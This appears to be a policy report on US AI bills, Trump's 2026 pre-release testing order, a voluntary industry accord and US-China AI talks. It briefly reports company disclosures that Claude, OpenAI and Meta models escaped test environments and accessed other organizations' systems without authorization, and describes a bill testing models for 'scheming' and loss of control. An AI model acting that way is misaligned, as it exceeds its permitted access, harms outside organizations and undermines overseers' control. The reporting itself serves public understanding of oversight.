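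## Bills in Congress on AGI competition and AGI risk

Congress would probably have to pass a law to give a federal office power over the release of AI models. Senators proposed such a law in December 2024, and two other senators proposed mandatory testing in September 2025, but neither bill came to a vote. Congress has put far more effort into keeping American chips away from China and arguing over whether states may regulate AI.

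A bill shows what its sponsors want, but it becomes policy only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Most bills never leave committee, so sponsors like to attach their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act.

Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table covers prominent measures since late 2024 that address AGI or catastrophic misuse, restrict China's access to AI technology, or stop states from regulating AI. It is not a representative sample, so the number of bills of each type is weak evidence about Congress as a whole.

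| Measure and lead sponsors | Type | Is AGI or superintelligence a stated concern? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (Romney, R) | Cautious | No | Died in January 2025 |
| Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China (Hawley, R) | Racing | No | In committee |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (House Republicans) | Racing | No | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
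| Remote Access Security Act (Lawler, R) | Racing | No | Passed the House |
| Chip Security Act (Cotton, R; Huizenga, R) | Racing | No | In talks on the 2027 defense act |
| GAIN AI Act (Banks, R; Warren, D) | Racing | No | Passed the Senate; left out of the 2026 defense act |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, R; Blumenthal, D) | Cautious | Yes | In committee |
| Pentagon committee on AGI (Rounds, R) | Dual-purpose | Yes | Law since December 2025 |
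| AI OVERWATCH Act (Mast, R) | Racing | No | In talks on the 2027 defense act |
| MATCH Act (Ricketts, R; Kim, D) | Racing | No | In talks on the 2027 defense act |

Only the provision for the Pentagon committee has become law. AGI and superintelligence are stated concerns in one cautious measure and one dual-purpose measure, but in none of the seven racing bills. Sponsors of the racing bills may still have had AGI in mind, but they evidently didn't need to mention it to make their case.

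Two broader bills from the previous Congress got further than the cautious bills in the table, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved both. A 2023 bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar covered AI research and accountability. A 2024 bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, and it reached the Senate's calendar on December 18, 2024, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Both bills expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

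### Two bills on extreme risks

Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act the next day, shortly before retiring from the Senate. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists one Republican, two Democrats and an independent as cosponsors. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) reproduces the bill, most of which, despite its title, would have put new duties on American companies.

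It would have covered general-purpose models, and models specialized in fields such as biology or hacking, if developers trained them with more than 10^26 operations. Release would have worked like this:

1. The developer tests the model with an evaluation designed by a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, and sends in the results.
2. The office may open a review, which it has to finish within 90 days.
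3. If the office finds that the model poses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer has not sufficiently reduced, it may prohibit the release.
4. The developer can ask for a second review.

The sponsors softened this with a "presumption of approval", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk. The closest it came to addressing misalignment was a study every two years of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", so MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* overstates its coverage by presenting it as a safeguard against misalignment as well as misuse. A senator who didn't believe in AGI could have voted for the bill out of fear that terrorists would use a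 chatbot to make a pathogen.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is much more clearly about AGI. Its opening section refers to AI advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program to test models above the same 10^26 threshold for loss of control and for "scheming", meaning that a model deceives its operators. Developers would have to give the department their code, training data and weights on request.

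The department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization would give the government more control than the commission's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, but a nationalized program could just as well be used for racing.

The penalty for releasing a model without taking part is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That yearly minimum is about 0.4% of the average amount Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google each spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. A rich company might find it affordable, though a court could impose more.

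A bigger weakness of the bill is that a developer may release a model that did badly in testing, as long as the developer takes part in the program and supplies what the department requests. The Energy Department would look for models that deceive their developers but could only report them. The office Romney proposed could have stopped a model that helps terrorists, but not one that deceives its developers.

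Both bans also apply only when a company releases a model externally, but an intelligence explosion would start with a model that a company was using internally for research. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly addresses this because its duty to cooperate begins when a developer takes steps to start a training run. The department could learn about such a model early, but it would have no power to stop the company from using it.

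By June 2026, the U.S. Senate had taken no action on the bill since referring it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

### Bills to keep AI technology from China

The chip bills have done better, partly because they have influential supporters in both parties. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* quotes a supporter who said American customers shouldn't have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". The Senate included the measure in its version of the 2026 defense act, but negotiators left it out of the final text after Nvidia lobbied against it. The shortage test in the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule uses a similar idea.

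Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Lawler told Congress that cloud access gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, the Associated Press reports. Commerce's rule of November 2026 covers much of the same activity, but a later administration could repeal a rule more easily than a law.

The Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at smuggling, would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) supports the bill, arguing that China has repeatedly diverted American chips to train its models. One way to detect diversion is for a server at a known location to send the chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away.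 A chip in Beijing could not reply that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur, over 4,000 kilometers away.

Another option is periodic inspection. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who expects AGI soon, complains that some of the deadlines are longer than Rehman's own AI timelines. The same technology could one day help verify an agreement with China to limit AI, but people can support the bill without wanting such an agreement.

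In 2026, supporters of tighter controls combined the Chip Security Act with two newer bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. FDD Action (2026) argues that ending service for machines already in China could make Huawei's equipment obsolete within a few years.

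*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that Senate leaders planned to put all three chips bills into the defense act for fiscal 2027. In August three conservative groups urged House leaders to do the same, calling "dominance" in advanced AI chips a matter of national and economic security. But Semafor noted that the White House opposed the bills. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act.

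The scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed helped the bills' supporters. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Smuggling, rivalry with China and anger at Nvidia are enough to explain the bills' progress. Legislators who expect AGI would have another reason to pass them, but there is little sign that this expectation is winning votes.

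### Hawley's two kinds of bill

On January 29, 2025, Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China. Two days earlier, alarm over a cheap, capable model from DeepSeek had erased nearly $600 billion of Nvidia's market value. The bill would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, as well as joint research and American investment in Chinese AI. Eight months later, Hawley proposed requiring American companies to submit their models for testing.

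This was consistent with the outline for a law that Hawley and Blumenthal had published in September 2023, which combined licenses for advanced AI models with export controls against China.

A simple explanation for the two bills is that Hawley distrusts both the Chinese government and large technology companies. The argument that slowing a rival buys time for safety could also connect them, but Hawley's testing requirement would apply to American companies even if China were ahead. Neither bill would speed up American AI, and passing both would probably slow AI in both countries. "Racing" and "cautious" therefore describe bills better than they describe legislators.

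### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The one measure on AGI that Congress has enacted orders the Pentagon to study it. It began as a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). A revised version became section 1535 of the 2026 defense act, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the final wording, and the changes made it more cautious:

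| | Rounds's bill | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| First task | Analyze technology that could lead to AGI | Write a policy on evaluating, adopting and governing AI beyond today's, and reducing its risks |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | For "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight", including ways for people to override AI |
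| Resources | Consider loans and purchase commitments | Estimate the money, staff and infrastructure needed |
| Definition of AGI | AI that could match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks | None |

Both versions of the measure also require the committee to assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against their use of it. This assessment would be useful whether the Pentagon wants to race or to prepare. It would also address a gap in the argument for an AGI Manhattan Project, whose supporters published little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

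The law gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. Its chairs are the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the military services. The committee must meet at least every three months. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part. The committee shuts down at the end of 2027.

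At the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee. The Pentagon had no duty to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the committee doesn't exist. They are more worried that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Very senior officers could easily leave the work to subordinates who write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the hard disagreements.

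The Pentagon's leadership may not welcome a cautious report. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the committee, but suggested that it focus on competition with China. Because the law gives the committee so little direction, its work will depend heavily on which officials and senators take an interest.

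### The fight over state AI laws

While Congress debated federal rules, states passed their own. California and New York, for example, require frontier companies to publish information about their safety practices. In May 2025 the House voted to block enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

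Abiri replies that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough to justify giving up safety rules for it. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a good answer to someone who thinks AI is an ordinary industry, but a weaker one to someone who expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion soon. Supporters of the ban, however, mostly didn't base their case on imminent AGI. They also objected on ordinary commercial grounds that companies would have to comply with 50 different sets of rules.

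The Senate removed the ban on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after Marsha Blackburn abandoned the five-year version they had negotiated. Many opponents were worried about children, musicians or states' rights, so the vote isn't evidence that 99 senators feared AGI, but it does show that invoking a race with China was not enough to save the ban.

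The ban's supporters tried again that winter, but negotiators dropped it from the 2026 defense act shortly before passage. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that can't cancel state AI laws by itself but tells the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

In 2026 supporters of blocking state AI laws began offering federal rules in exchange. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these developers would also face audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft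 within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Letting the government block models would revive the strongest power in Romney's bill.

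Such a trade could leave American AI more restrained than it is now, even though it began as an attempt to remove restraints. State laws can require companies to disclose risks, but a federal power to block a release would apply across the country. Supporters of caution face the risk that Congress could weaken the federal half of the trade and keep the ban on state laws. Basumallik and colleagues thought the 2027 defense act might carry the next attempt.

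## Pre-release testing of frontier models: the order postponed and signed in 2026

While the Senate's testing bills waited in committee, alarm over one model led the White House to write its own testing policy. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, fearing that hackers would use it to attack critical infrastructure. The company shared the model with the government and, through a program called Project Glasswing, with a few technology companies and financial institutions (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). They could then repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

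Earlier models could already find software bugs. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* lists Mythos among the newer models that can chain several exploits into one attack. For example, one flaw might let an intruder into a network as an ordinary user, and another might give that user an administrator's powers. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

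Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the government's response, perhaps because banks are obvious targets. On April 30 the administration blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Kahn calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing for one model. The block restrained a frontier company more than anything in the order that followed, and it was not based on any published rule.

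OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Anthropic's Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the US government did not scrutinize its spread in the same way. Officials may have worried more about Mythos because it came first and was stronger. They may also have trusted Anthropic less, since the Pentagon was removing its products at the time.

### The draft order

The White House spent weeks negotiating an executive order with agencies and briefed the leading companies on it. A leaked draft, which Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, analyze, mostly concerned the government's own computer defenses. The part on frontier models would have worked roughly like this:

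1. A developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold, using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 90 days before release.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early and fix their systems.

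All of this was voluntary. The frontier companies already let CAISI test their models, but Kahn points out that its staff don't necessarily have access to classified information or the NSA's expertise in hacking. An anonymous former official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that earlier testing had involved a lot of "hand holding" from the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves.

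A 90-day window would have given the testers a heavy workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six qualified and agencies kept each for the full window, they would be examining about six models at any time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

### Why Trump postponed it

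On May 20 the White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, that the United States was leading China, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

His explanation is on the record, but most of the story behind it isn't:

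| Account | Basis |
|---|---|
| Trump wanted to protect the lead over China | His own words to reporters |
| Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, opposed a licensing system | Her social media post |
| David Sacks called Trump that morning and "derailed" the order | An unnamed official |
| Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump | Unnamed sources |
| Trump "just hates regulation" | One unnamed source |
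| Bessent wanted the order signed | Press reports without a named source |

Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but kept his influence. Kahn cites reports that Sacks attended briefings on the order and indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. Then, according to *Politico*, he warned Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later president could easily make it mandatory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted".

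Wiles's position on the draft is less clear. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had suggested reviewing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Wiles replied that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". She was objecting to mandatory approval, which the draft also ruled out, so her reply doesn't show that she opposed the draft.

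Testing had support both inside and outside the AI industry. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the voluntary system. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists wanted mandatory testing and approval. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% favored testing before release.

The argument about China was weak in this case. A 90-day wait would have delayed a model's release, but its developer could have kept training the next one. Participation was also voluntary. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) adds that China largely caught up with American AI while imposing much heavier rules. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots and test them with thousands of politically sensitive questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be "correct". Some companies waited months for approval.

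Chinese AI might have advanced faster without the rules, so this doesn't prove that they were harmless. Sheehan gives more weight to researchers, capital and computing power. But if months of compulsory censorship tests didn't stop China from catching up, an optional security test was unlikely to make the United States lose its lead.

### What changed by June 2

Trump signed the order privately 12 days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed order nearly identical to the draft that *Politico* had published on May 22, and the lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes it as a narrowed version of an order with stricter requirements, but the texts hardly support that description.

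| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Clause disclaiming mandatory licensing | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that institute |

Axios' source credits Sacks with keeping the system voluntary and says that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause on licensing. They may have done so in earlier negotiations, but both features were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign. Sacks seems to have gained only a shorter window from the postponement. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, formerly Vice President JD Vance's counsel, concludes that Sacks may have won the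 delay but lost the larger dispute.

So the dispute over China shortened an optional test by 60 days. The administration still adopted a form of pre-release testing, which it had shown little interest in a year earlier. But it presented the order as part of a racing policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order alongside Trump's repeal of Biden's AI policies and his efforts to keep the United States dominant.

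### Duties, deadlines and enforcement

The text in the Federal Register gives federal agencies plenty to do and AI developers nothing that they must do.

| Who | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Security and military agencies | Strengthen defenses of government networks | July 2 |
| Treasury, with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes | July 2 |
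| White House budget office | Look for grants to fund AI tools that detect flaws | July 2 |
| Government personnel office | Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | August 1 |
| Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Write the classified tests and design the voluntary framework | August 1 |
| Attorney general | Give priority to prosecuting people who hack with AI | None |
| AI developers | None | None |

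The licensing clause says only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit, but it doesn't forbid one under another law. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump couldn't have created a licensing system anyway without relying on a statute, and the order invokes none in particular.

The same analysis notes that the 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports, including Sheehan's, wrongly describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say how long partners have exclusive access. A company and the government could therefore agree to withhold a model from everyone else indefinitely. That would be a much stronger restraint than a month's delay, but it would also protect favored companies from competitors, and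 it would still need the developer's consent.

The order gives agencies no power to delay a model that does badly in testing, so any restraint has to come from the companies. On June 9, a week after the signing and before the framework existed, Anthropic launched a model of the same class as Mythos for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. CAISI may have tested the new model first, but it was up to Anthropic to decide that it was now safe enough to sell.

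### The unpublished framework

In July the administration was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Stan (2026), *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

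OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The government classified the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model. It didn't classify the framework itself, but it didn't publish it either. The White House wouldn't say when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

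It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks would be useful to hackers. But this doesn't explain withholding the rules on who gets early access, or the number of models that agencies have examined. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the system has found any flaws or delayed any releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein had defended the draft as an improvement on officials getting access through back channels and setting terms case by case, but an unpublished framework loses much of that advantage.

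The best public information about dangerous model behavior that summer came from the companies. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

These incidents didn't fit the June order well. The order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to hack, but in Anthropic's cases nobody had told the model to attack those systems. The incidents would count as loss of control under Hawley and Blumenthal's broad definition, though not under the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the companies could still stop their models.

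### The accord, the new name and the task force

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, together with the leaders of Nvidia and five AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for a team inside each company to check that company's controls, in addition to the outside auditors and board committees.

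The accord is broader than the June order. It covers alignment and biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, it applies during training, and it asks companies to make sure their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The wording is evidently a response to the summer's incidents.

The accord's enforcement is even weaker than that of the order, which at least gave agencies deadlines. The accord relies on companies to appoint and heed their own auditors. The signatories acknowledged that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

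On the same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but imposed no safety duty. The order applies to official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law.

Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force instead, though it may be a version of the same idea. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Vance and Bessent are members, as Carter reported, along with the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

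According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force is meant to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles. Trump's announcement listed people for it to consult, from religious groups to AI companies, but gave it no duty to test models and no power over their release. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter, which fits racing and caution equally well.

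### The request for an antitrust waiver

The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work needn't wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

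There is no public sign that Amodei got the waiver. The accord is the closest thing to an official response, since a president who signs a document calling for such meetings presumably doesn't want his Justice Department to punish companies for holding them. But his signature doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The Defense Production Act offers a partial solution, because it lets a president approve some voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defense in court. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

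### "Hoax" and "guardrails"

Trump's remarks over the fall seem inconsistent. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

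The change is smaller than it sounds. Trump had applied the same condition in May, when he accepted the idea of testing but rejected anything that might threaten the US lead in AI. Someone can also dismiss the idea that AI will cause extinction and still want to protect banks from hackers.

Politics probably helped soften his tone ahead of the November 3 midterm elections. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

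### Fear of AGI, or of cyberattack?

The June order is mostly a response to the danger of cyberattack. Hacking ability is the only criterion for review, so a model that could help design a pathogen or deceive its developers would not be reviewed if it were mediocre at hacking. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also traces the order to worries about what models like Mythos could do to national security and the economy.

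The timing supports this explanation. The White House had access to forecasts of imminent AGI since at least March 2025, when Anthropic sent its own. The administration wrote a testing order only after it saw a model that could break into real systems. Bessent could support that order without any opinion on when AI would match humans at everything.

Belief in AGI may still have mattered indirectly. Anthropic's leaders had long expected very powerful AI and prepared for dangerous models. A company without that outlook might have started selling Mythos immediately, and officials might have learned of its abilities from an attack. The draft's opponents also treated it as an AGI measure when they blamed "doomers", although its text is about software flaws.

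An official who feared AGI would have wanted the review to start earlier. The review has the same gap as the release bans in the Senate's testing bills, because the 30 days begin only when a company plans to share a model with outside partners. Until then, the company could use the model for its own research without offering it to the government for review. The accord covers models in training, but its reports go to the company's own board.

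## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

In Washington, opponents of stricter testing kept arguing that China would gain from any American delay. An agreement with China would address that objection, but the argument for racing implies that one is unlikely, because neither country could trust the other to go slowly. Officials who fully accepted the argument for racing should have had little interest in talks, yet both Biden and Trump agreed to them.

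### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI at their summit in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American side, was also one of the five officials behind the chip controls meant to slow China down.

Both governments called the meeting "constructive", according to *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). But the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the lack of results partly to who attended, and want future delegations to pair senior officials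 with technical experts.

Six months later, on November 16, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American text. This is still the most specific commitment on AI that the two countries have put in writing. It required nothing new of the United States, since Biden had three weeks earlier barred his agencies from automating the deployment of nuclear weapons. Getting China to agree was more of an achievement, because American officials had been publicly urging it to make such a commitment since May.

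The statement covers only the final decision to launch. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to decide ordered a launch in response, a human would still have been in control in the sense the two leaders agreed on. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a Beijing university, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

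The governments held no second session before Biden left office. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was still calling for the official talks to resume, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

### How the talks restarted

The talks revived a month after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Carnegie Endowment argued that Chinese models would probably soon have comparable hacking abilities, and that a model built in either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere. On May 14, two years to the day after the Geneva meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", as Lawder (2026) put it in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Five days later,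 China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Keeping terrorists and criminals from using the best models was a narrower aim than preparing for AGI, and two governments can share it while racing each other. Bessent also said that staying ahead of China was "of utmost importance". A week later Trump postponed his testing order to protect that lead.

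The weekend before Xi was due in Washington in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places these AI discussions within consultations on trade. That gives AI a regular place on the agenda of two officials who meet often, but they spend most of their time negotiating tariffs, and MacCarthy and Schonander concluded from the Geneva talks that delegations should include technical experts.

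Trump lowered expectations on the day of the summit by writing that he wanted to leave super intelligence, by then his government's name for all AI, "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). At the White House, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presents Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. But Xi's phrase is ambiguous. Lonergan points out that China also sees AI as a security risk to the regime and the party, so AI that freely answers politically sensitive questions may count as out of control too.

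### What each government says they agreed

The White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published separate accounts of the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the two governments' accounts of that meeting had much less in common.

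| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | The same | No |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; next exchange *by* November | "AI Dialogue"; next exchange *in* November | Yes, if the governments announce its meetings |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Only that it exists |
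| Guardrails, November 2026 | Trump: "at least minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned | No |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent: humans always involved | Not mentioned | No |

None of these commitments is legally binding, but the first three are in writing, and the two accounts of them match closely. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry left that out and kept writing "AI".

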